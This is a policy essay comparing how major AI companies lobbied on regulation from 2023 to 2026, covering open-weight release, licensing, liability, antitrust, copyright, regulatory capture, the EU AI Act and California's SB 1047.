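Meta argued that openness makes models safer. Zuckerberg compared open models to open-source software, which he said is generally considered more secure because more people can find problems and share fixes.

The comparison holds for finding problems. Outsiders who have the weights can run experiments that a hosted service would not allow, and Anthropic expected its own auditors to need that access one day. Warner, who was otherwise sceptical, said users had quickly got past ChatGPT's guardrails, and he saw this as a reason to let more friendly hackers test models.

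Fixing problems is different, because the person running a model may not be the one at risk. A bank that runs insecure software has every reason to install a repair, since the repair protects the bank. Someone who uses a model to write malicious software is the attacker, and has no reason to install a repair that protects other people.

Developers could also get much of the scrutiny that comes with open release without publishing anything. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, suggested opening a model's earlier training checkpoints to outside researchers so that they could study how its abilities developed. But the developer chooses the researchers, and may leave out its harshest critics.

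### Access, competition and American leadership

Clegg wrote that it was unsustainable for a few large corporations to keep the technology to themselves, according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is 'the way forward'*. Start-ups and universities could not afford to train such models, but they could adapt one that Meta had published. The senators had conceded much of this in their letter. By March 2024, Meta was reporting that federal agencies were building tools on Llama 2.

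But this kind of competition depends on a rich company continuing to publish its models. LeCun told the committee that the trained weights were the expensive part and that only large companies could produce them. In its 2024 filing, Meta acknowledged that publishing a model might not make business sense, and cited estimates that training one would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. A start-up that built its product on Llama could keep using the old weights but had no guarantee of new ones.

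Publishing weights also gives access to people the government would rather exclude. Warner warned that it helps foreign governments as well as hobbyists. Ding pointed out that OpenAI could keep Chinese developers off ChatGPT because it controlled the service. But Alibaba was already offering Llama 2 to its cloud customers outside China.

LeCun replied that openness would keep America ahead. He wrote that by publishing its tools, the country could improve them faster than its adversaries could "access and build on those models". This is puzzling, since an adversary can download the weights on the same day as everyone else. His better argument, taken from Ding, was that the United States spreads new technology through its economy faster than China does, so it gains more from a tool that both can use. Ding counted 159 American universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers,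 against 29 in China.

Ding did not draw LeCun's conclusion. He favoured openness for basic infrastructure, such as internet protocols, but was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce the harms from specific powerful models. A lead in adopting technology may make the whole economy more productive, but it offers little protection against a military laboratory or a criminal gang, which needs only a few capable people.

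Zuckerberg also said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that he thought it better for American companies to set the standard because they could work with their government. Withholding American models would achieve less if foreign developers were going to publish such models anyway. But the government's influence over an American model largely ends when the company publishes the weights.

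### How dangerous the models were

Clegg called language models "quite stupid" the day after Llama 2 came out (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He thought talk of a threat to humanity had "run ahead of the technology" and that people were exaggerating concerns about open models (LBC, 2023, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*). By November he was comparing such fears to past moral panics over video games and the bicycle, and warning against premature regulation (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

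LeCun told the senators that the models could not plan and had little ability to reason. He also said that developers had been publishing language models for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far".

This was fair about catastrophes in 2023. Even Amodei, who was far more worried, said that summer that models could supply the missing steps for a biological weapon only incompletely and unreliably. But smaller harms had already occurred. According to the senators' letter, people had used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people. Three years without a disaster from weak models is also little evidence that stronger models would be safe.

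Meta's case depends on this premise more than on any other. Publishing a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would also attract scrutiny and help start-ups, but hardly anyone would think those benefits sufficient reason to publish it. Clegg accepted that more advanced systems "may necessitate a different response", and Zuckerberg promised to reconsider if systems got "close to the level of superintelligence". That is very late to reconsider, because a model could give real help with a weapon while remaining worse than an expert at most other work. Neither man proposed a test or said who would apply it. Meta could not recall a model once it was published, so it would have to stop before publishing a dangerous one.

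In 2024 Meta offered a more precise way to decide, based on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already do. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. But it can mislead over a series of releases. If each new open model is 20 per cent more capable than the last, however capability is measured, the fifth is about two and a half times as capable as the model before the first, although no developer added more than 20 per cent at a time.

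### Could a company publish a model above the threshold?

Llama 2 would have fallen outside the other companies' proposals. Training it took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic suggested as a threshold for registration. Even Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, took only about 3.8 × 10^25. The proposals did, however, threaten Meta's freedom to publish later models.

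Whether a developer can publish a model trained above the threshold may depend on whether the model is harmless in itself or safe only because filters on the developer's servers block dangerous requests.

| Company | Model that tests as harmless | Model that is safe only behind filters |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No | No |
| OpenAI | Perhaps, if the licence allows it | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Yes, after registration and outside testing | No, if it exceeds the risk threshold |
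| Google | Yes | Yes, with possible liability afterwards |
| Meta | Yes | The developer decides |

Microsoft never asked for a ban on open release. It wrote that it did not aim to regulate "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", and it called smaller open-source models important. But it wanted highly capable models to run only in licensed data centres, for permitted uses, with monitoring afterwards. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot meet those conditions, because anyone can then run the model elsewhere. Microsoft also noted that many experts considered keeping the weights secret essential for security. Smith may have been recognising this problem when he asked Congress in September to consider the effect on open-source models, though he did not propose an exemption.

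OpenAI proposed exempting open projects below its threshold from licences and audits. A developer above the threshold would need a licence that could require state-of-the-art security, and publishing the weights would probably not meet that requirement. A regulator might still allow publication if testing had found the model harmless.

Under the rising threshold in OpenAI's NTIA comment, if OpenAI showed that a hosted model was safe, another developer could also build and publish an equally capable model without a licence. But the hosted model might be safe partly because OpenAI filters its answers and bans abusive customers, and the published model would have neither protection. To prevent this, regulators would need separate thresholds for hosted and published models.

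Under Anthropic's scheme, open release would count as deployment, and a model that passed its tests could be released. A model above the risk threshold would need adequate safeguards, and testers would have to check whether brief fine-tuning could remove them. Removing dangerous material from the training data might sometimes be enough, but teaching the model to refuse would not. Anthropic's suggestion of tracking exports of weights adds little for open releases, because weights on a public website are immediately available in almost every country.

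Google asked for clear liability rules, under which the developer of an open system could be held liable after someone was harmed. Its proposals did not include a general power to stop a model's release.

### Meta since 2023

Meta made its fullest defence of openness in its March 2024 filing, where it urged the government to "minimize restrictive limitations on open source". It noted that Washington had once restricted exports of browser encryption, but later dropped many of the limits and came to prefer open encryption tools itself. Openness is easier to defend for encryption than for AI, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it.

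The filing also warned that keeping a model closed creates "an illusion of security", since thieves can take the weights. That is true, and the leak of LLaMA's weights supports it. But an open release gives the weights to everybody, not only to a group that steals them and keeps them secret.

By then Meta was describing its own limits on open release. It had published only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, a system that could imitate voices, and had not released a model that decodes images from brain activity. For some very advanced models, it suggested giving the weights to researchers first, to allow time to understand the risks. It had tried this with LLaMA, but the arrangement lasted only a few days.

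Washington mostly accepted Meta's case. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict them yet. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. It abandoned the rule in May 2025.

Meta then became more cautious without any law requiring it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. This was roughly the reconsideration he had promised the Senate, although he again gave no criterion for deciding what to publish. LeCun left the company at the end of that year. Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its weights private. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Meta had said that cost and business interests would affect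 such decisions.

Chinese developers had meanwhile taken the lead in open-weight models, which Meta had wanted for the United States. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Alibaba and Moonshot also released strong models, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Meta had warned in 2024 that other countries would take the lead if Washington restricted open release. China did so even though Washington had imposed no such restriction.

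Their lead strengthens the argument from marginal risk. An American licence requirement that stopped Meta from publishing a model no better than Moonshot's would protect almost nobody. A licence requirement would still matter for a model well ahead of anything public, the kind OpenAI and Microsoft had in mind. Microsoft's scheme could also keep an unlicensed Chinese model out of American data centres, but it could not stop someone who had downloaded the weights from running them on their own computers if they had enough chips.

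## Liability, competition law and copyright

In 2023 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on who should pay when an AI model causes harm. A developer cannot recall a published model, so a lawsuit may be the only remedy for someone it harms. Anthropic and Google also wanted to know how far rivals could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and they asked for changes to the law on copyright and personal data. These requests were only a few lines each and drew much less attention than licensing, though they would have changed the companies' legal exposure.

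### Who should pay for harm

Anthropic objected to making model developers "solely responsible for all potential harms", arguing that they cannot predict or control everything people do with a general-purpose model. It wrote that companies that build commercial products on a model should expect some liability, and that end users and companies that deploy AI have a duty of care. It suggested dividing liability according to how much a company had customised the model (for example, by adding new data), how carefully customers and users had been vetted, and what the model was used for. It did not say how much each factor should count.

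Anthropic also conceded that "carefully tailored" liability rules could penalise companies that fail to evaluate their systems adequately and disclose the risks. Without such a penalty, a developer may be legally safer not testing its models, because a victim's lawyer can use a record of any fault it finds in court, and if it never ran the test it can say it did not know.

Google asked governments to clarify liability for the misuse of AI systems by researchers, creators, implementers and end users, including open-source systems "as appropriate". The request was easy to agree on because it did not say which of them should pay more. Many others also wanted clarity. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports similar requests from Public Knowledge and CSET.

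Altman was almost as vague before the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023. He told Senator Durbin that companies like OpenAI "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, but that users and people who build products on them do too. He told Senator Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the 1996 law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. That law fits chatbots poorly because they generate their own answers.

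Senator Hawley doubted that a new agency would work and suggested letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court, alone or in a class action. Altman thought existing laws already allowed this ("Can't people sue us?") but agreed that clearer ones would be good. Gary Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of being sued is powerful in itself. That threat is probably weaker for a start-up that may not exist when the case ends than for a company with a lot to lose.

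### A patient who gets bad advice

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a developer's model on medical records and sells it to a clinic as an advice service. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the service about painkillers. It recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding when taken with warfarin. The patient is hospitalized and loses $1 million in medical costs and earnings.

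| Proposal | Start-up | Clinic | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's factors | Probably pays most, because it customised the model and chose the use | Pays something if it failed in its duty of care | Pays less, unless it vetted the start-up badly or hid a known fault |
| Google's request | Depends on the clarified law | Depends on the clarified law | Depends on the clarified law |
| Altman's testimony | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility | Shares responsibility |
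| Hawley's right to sue | Patient can sue | Patient can sue | Patient can sue |

A developer that had vetted the start-up before allowing a medical use, as Anthropic's terms required, could show that it had been careful. But having approved that use, it could hardly argue that it had not foreseen it.

How much the patient receives also depends on whether the companies at fault are jointly liable, which neither Anthropic nor Google addressed. Suppose a court assigns 60 per cent of the blame for a $1 million loss to the start-up, 25 per cent to the clinic and 15 per cent to the developer, and the start-up has only $100,000 and no insurance. If each pays only its own share, the patient gets $500,000. If all three are jointly liable, the patient can collect the missing $500,000 from the clinic and the developer. The Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group, asked NTIA for joint liability and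 compared it to the principle that the polluter pays.

There is a good argument for giving developers a larger share of the liability when the fault was in the original model. If 200 start-ups each spend $50,000 testing the same model for dangerous drug combinations, they spend $10 million in total. The developer could run the test once for $50,000 and fix the fault for everybody. But if a start-up's fine-tuning introduced the fault, the start-up is in the best position to find it. Anthropic's first factor covers faults introduced by fine-tuning better than faults in the original model.

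The patient also has to prove what went wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told NTIA that victims may not even know an AI system was involved, let alone how its developer trained it. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their evaluation methods and results, but not necessarily to the public if that would reveal confidential information. A patient might therefore need a court order to see the relevant results.

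Congress does not appear to have enacted Hawley's right to sue or any general rule for dividing AI liability, so the patient would rely mainly on state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims over her son's death against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, which she said had supplied the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much each should pay. California's SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's concession. It lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks the law's publishing and reporting rules, but the money does not go to victims.

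By March 2025 Google was warning Washington against onerous obligations, including liability for how people use AI systems, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025).

### Why agreeing on safety could break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm.

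If rival AI companies agree to delay their best models, they restrict output, as cartels traditionally do. Customers wait longer for a better product, and no company has to worry that another will overtake it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines output restrictions among other antitrust concerns. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) described a "critical tension" between cooperation on AI and competition law two years before the companies raised the matter with Washington.

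A good motive may not save such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it makes no agreement. The legal website Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are notified, pause work on similar models, and resume once they meet safety thresholds. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and it varies with how firmly the developers commit.

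Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what coordination existing law allows. It thought "sensible coordination around consumer-friendly standards" seemed possible but wanted confirmation. Google asked for "safe harbors" for open collaboration on safety research across industries and with governments. A safe harbor protects anyone who stays within stated limits.

Guidance is quicker because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can issue it without Congress, but it only explains how those agencies read the law. Private parties can still sue, and courts can disagree with the agencies. A safe harbour written into law would offer stronger protection, and Lawfare suggests that Congress could model one on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. However, companies might use it to hide a cartel. Google's wording covered only research, which reduced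 that risk but also narrowed what the safe harbour could do.

| What rival developers agree to do | Likely legal risk | Anthropic's guidance | Google's safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a newly found way around safeguards | Low | Could confirm that it is lawful | Would probably cover it |
| Develop a common test for help with weapons | Fairly low if anyone can use the test | Could set conditions | Would probably cover it |
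| Hold back every model that fails the test | Much higher | Could explain the risk but not remove it | Would probably not cover it |

In 2026 the companies were mainly interested in competition law. On September 21, nine days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Associated Press reported on a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit claims that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Damages could be large because successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million.

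AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

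The requests for an antitrust exemption and a safety law can fit together, since an exemption could cover the time before Congress passes the law. Once the law required companies to wait, as Amodei proposed in November, they would no longer need an agreement with each other, which is a reason to give any exemption an end date. Companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking the Sherman Act.

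Lawyers disagree about how much the companies need new antitrust protection. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Analysis on Just Security, a law and policy website, is less optimistic. Companies can ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. A federal law reduces the risk for joint research that companies register with the government, but registering generally requires a formal arrangement, which fast-moving safety work often lacks.

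Anthropic's more modest request has not fared well either. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By May the agencies were seeking public comment on possible new guidance, as a comment from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) shows. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still carried a debate over whether existing law was enough.

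### Copyright and training data

AI companies train their models on huge collections of text and images, much of it under copyright. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Google wanted copyright systems that allow "appropriate and fair use" of protected works while giving publishers and creators "choice and control over reproduction". These aims can conflict, because a developer has to copy a work to train on it. Publishers who control that copy can refuse to let Google train on their work, but they have little say over training if they control only the copies that appear in a chatbot's answers. Google did not say which copies it meant, though in September 2023 it gave websites a way to keep their pages out of the training data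 for Bard.

Rights holders replied that they first needed to know what the companies had used. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) concentrates on accountability and transparency when AI systems ingest copyrighted works. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, told NTIA that owners could not trace infringement without such transparency. This is a strong objection to relying on opt-outs, because authors cannot easily refuse undisclosed uses of their work.

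Altman's tone was more generous than Google's, but he promised little. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit OpenAI to getting artists' consent before training on their copyrighted work, he replied that Jukebox, the OpenAI music generator she had mentioned, was only a research release. He said that creators deserved control over their work and should benefit from the technology, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's record contains no commitment to get their consent.

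On June 12, 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office's *USCO Comment to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023) announced a planned inquiry into whether fair use covers training AI on copyrighted work. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same court found for Meta because the writers suing it had shown too little harm to their market. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Neither ruling binds other courts, and Congress does not appear to have settled the matter since.

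### Personal data on the open web

Google also asked for privacy laws that protect personal information and for a legal framework covering the "incidental use" of such information when models train on the open web. A developer copying millions of pages will inevitably collect some personal details, such as a telephone number on an old club page, and could not ask everyone concerned for permission.

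NTIA notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes made companies destroy algorithms they developed with unlawfully obtained data. If the FTC applied that remedy to a large language model, the developer could lose a training run worth over $100 million because a small part of the data was obtained unlawfully.

But the person whose number was on the tennis club's page may have expected only other members to read it. A chatbot could give it to a stranger, and removing the page afterwards would not remove the number from the model. When Senator Ossoff asked about data already on the public web, Altman said people should be able to keep their data out of training, then explained that he meant what they type into ChatGPT, not public web data.

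The United States still has no general federal privacy law. Many state privacy laws exempt lawfully public information, which already gives developers part of what Google wanted.

### Who owns what a model makes

Anthropic raised the question of who owns the text, pictures and music that models produce. It noted that courts and copyright authorities would not let an AI system own copyright, and said this left customers unsure of their rights. It suggested that Congress might need to pass new copyright laws or create a "sui generis" right (a separate right designed for the purpose) to give ownership to the system's developer, its user or both.

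Copyright is meant to encourage people to create, but a model produces work without that incentive. Anthropic wrote that the policy goals behind copyright "do not apply to AI", which is as much an argument against extending ownership as for it. A program that composed one tune a second would produce about 31.5 million a year. If its owner held rights in all of them, musicians might face claims over melodies they had never heard, unless the new law protected independent creation.

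The European precedent is discouraging. The European Union created a separate right for databases in 1996 to encourage companies to make more of them, but in 2005 the European Commission found that the right's effect on production was unproven.

American authorities have mostly rejected Anthropic's suggestion. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that nobody had made the case for a new right, and that existing law could protect the human contribution to a work made with AI. Two months later a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. A songwriter who rewrites a model's melody may own copyright in the changes, but the office considers that someone who only types a prompt generally owns no copyright in the output.

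## Whether the requests served the companies themselves

Most of what the companies wanted on liability, competition law and copyright would have saved them money or legal trouble. OpenAI and Microsoft's request for licensing is harder to explain, because they were asking the government to restrain their own work. Many critics concluded that the two companies expected licences to restrain mainly their rivals.

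### The capture argument

The critics accused them of regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971. Applied to licences for AI, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A licence costs a new company more, relative to its size, than an established one.
2. The companies that asked for licences expected to get them.
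3. Licences would therefore have protected those companies from competition.
4. This protection is the best explanation of why they asked.

People with very different politics argued in 2023 that the regulation AI companies requested would serve the companies themselves. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, said that requiring a licence to train models would concentrate power further. The investor Marc Andreessen compared AI executives who wanted regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. The free-market writers Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson attacked licensing, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Gary Marcus raised the same concern when he testified alongside Altman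 at the May hearing. In October, Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture.

Some of the accusers had interests of their own, though they could still be right. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away, and Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations seem to benefit themselves.

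AI regulation seems prone to capture. Lawmakers who know little about a technology turn to experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these are often the dominant companies. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so relying on companies' expertise isn't capture in itself. Congress never passed a licensing law, so OpenAI and Microsoft could at most have attempted capture.

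### Who would have paid for a licence

The claim about costs is sound but limited. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) also notes, and the same is true of data-centre licences. But the 2023 proposals had thresholds meant to spare small developers. Altman told the Senate that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that one danger of regulation was a burden only large companies could bear.

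Suppose a licence costs $10 million per model in testing, security and legal work. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would cost about $1.2 million in rented computing. It is far below the threshold and doesn't need a licence, which would cost more than eight times as much as the training run and would probably end the project. A newcomer training the trillion-parameter model would spend nearly $140 million on computing, so the licence would add about 7 per cent, an unwelcome expense but unlikely to decide whether the company enters the market. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

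Delay might hurt a newcomer more than the fee would, since an established company can earn money from its existing products while it waits. The exemption for small developers would also cover fewer of them if regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with more efficient training. An exemption based on size would not have helped Meta, which could afford a licence but would have had trouble meeting Microsoft's conditions while publishing its weights. The capture argument is therefore stronger if the rivals are open models rather than small companies.

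OpenAI and Microsoft almost certainly expected to meet the conditions they proposed, since many of these, such as outside red teaming and staged release, resembled what they already did. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up. However, a company that sincerely wanted good rules would probably also recommend the precautions it already took, so OpenAI's expectation that it would qualify tells us little about its motive.

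### What each company sold

Google and Meta did not ask for licences, although they were also large incumbents. Fortune (2024) reported worries that regulation would favour a select few developers, and named all five companies as examples. If size explained the companies' requests, all five should have wanted much the same thing.

Google's preference for existing regulators could also have been self-interested. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology firms have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. That is plausible for Google, which had long experience with the agencies that oversaw its products. But if asking for a new regulator and opposing one both count as evidence of capture, the theory fits any position and does little to explain why a company chose the one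 it did.

The companies' business models do better.

| Business | Rules it would favour | What the companies asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to models on their own servers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Strict security for highly capable models, which open rivals could not meet | OpenAI wanted licences; Anthropic wanted registration and testing |
| Selling cloud computing (Microsoft, Google) | Licensed data centres | Microsoft wanted them; Google did not ask |
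| Building AI into existing products (Google, Microsoft) | Rules for each use, applied by familiar regulators | Google wanted this generally; Microsoft wanted it for most applications |
| Giving models away (Meta) | No limits on publishing weights | Meta wanted this |

Meta's requests fit its business interests best, and Microsoft's also fit well. Axios grouped the companies in a similar way in 2024, with Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems were mostly closed, on one side and Meta and Google, which were promoting more open ones, on the other. But business interests don't easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which sold nearly the same thing, asked for different rules, or why Google, which had a cloud business, didn't ask for data centres to be licensed.

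The five companies' positions were not fully independent. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so its support for OpenAI's licensing proposal is weak evidence that the two companies reached the same conclusion separately. Google had also invested in Anthropic, but those two companies disagreed.

### What they believed about the risk

A simpler explanation is that the companies disagreed about the danger. OpenAI's leaders and Amodei thought AI could pose grave dangers within a decade, while Nick Clegg of Meta played those dangers down. That disagreement would naturally lead them to want different laws, regardless of their business interests.

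This explains Anthropic's and Meta's requests well but Google's poorly. In May 2023, Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement with Altman and Amodei that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, Google told NTIA that it preferred existing regulators.

Belief and interest are also hard to separate because each can produce the other. People who fear AI may found a company like Anthropic, and people whose company gives models away have a reason to think the models are harmless. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a company's beliefs and interests would lead it to make different requests.

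Altman wrote in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI was founded, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. OpenAI had no market share to protect then, so the belief was probably sincere. Commercial interest may still have influenced the particular rule he proposed eight years later.

Another kind of evidence is what employees say when they disagree with their employer. In September 2024, employees of leading AI companies publicly supported a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote in a letter that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. Many such employees own shares in their companies and had little to gain personally. The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies really feared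 these risks, but the signers did not set company policy.

A third kind of evidence is how companies reacted when legislators in Europe and California proposed rules that would soon apply to them.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In June 2023, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for regulation, TIME published documents about OpenAI's earlier lobbying on the European Union's AI Act. Perrigo had obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

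The EU's AI Act puts strict duties, such as human oversight, on AI systems it classes as "high risk". In June 2022, OpenAI staff told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would fall into this class. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI's position matched that of Microsoft and Google, which wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose a risky use, not those that built the general model.

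OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought labels would be enough. It also asked to be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

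The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on June 14, 2023. It left out both the amendment OpenAI disliked and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave foundation models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another civil liberties group, said that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when they offered to make its own safety measures a legal minimum.

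OpenAI replied that it supported the EU's goal of ensuring AI is built and used safely, that policymakers had asked for its views, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. A spokesperson added that the company had supported the separate category for foundation models.

The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before ChatGPT came out. GPT-3 was weak by 2023 standards, so an exemption for it is consistent with wanting licences only for much more capable successors. It is also hard to know how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered, since Microsoft and Google were asking for much the same thing. But both positions were convenient for OpenAI, which accepted strict rules for models it had not built and resisted them for the products it was selling. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though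 he soon withdrew the threat.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a closer test because it resembled what several of the companies had proposed. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described it that June, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training, a developer would have to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would need outside audits starting in 2028. Operators of large computing clusters would have to check customers who bought enough computing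 to train a covered model.

The scheme used Anthropic's compute figure from 2023, and its customer checks were close to Microsoft's. It also included compulsory outside testing, which both companies had demanded. A new state division would have overseen the scheme, somewhat like the federal agency that Altman and Microsoft had wanted, but it would not have issued licences, as the committee explicitly said.

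| Company | Response in 2024 | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support only if amended; later, benefits probably exceed costs | Too much enforcement before any harm; too much power for a new agency |
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security belongs to the federal government; innovation would suffer |
| Google | Opposed | California would become a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed | Would deter innovation and open release |
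| Microsoft | Opposed, according to The Markup | Not reported |

Meta's response was the most consistent with its 2023 position. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models for fear of being held responsible for everything people did with them. The same article quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. *Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* (Bensinger, 2024) attributes a similar remark to Meta, so one of the two articles may have confused the two companies' letters.

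Microsoft's case is the least documented. The Markup mentions the company's "lengthy" letter to lawmakers but does not report the objections in it. Microsoft had proposed customer checks and outside testing a year earlier, so it should have had to explain what was wrong with these.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on August 21 that it supported the aim of developing highly capable models safely, but that Washington should regulate them. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to giving state agencies responsibility for biological and nuclear dangers, it disputed who would enforce the safety protocols,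 not what they required.

OpenAI had always asked for federal licences, so opposing a state law did not directly contradict its earlier position. But the letter endorsed much weaker federal measures, which would have supported the government's AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education. It did not mention licences, and by 2025 Altman had turned against them.

In July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it could not support the bill as written. It wanted developers to decide what went into their safety plans and publish them. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, failed to follow its plan, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new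 for officials to know which precautions worked, and that they might well make companies adopt the wrong ones.

That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in July 2023, when Amodei asked senators to make developers pass safety tests before release. Anthropic also wanted to delete the customer checks, saying they duplicated "existing federal requirements", although the Commerce Department's customer-identification rule was still only a proposal.

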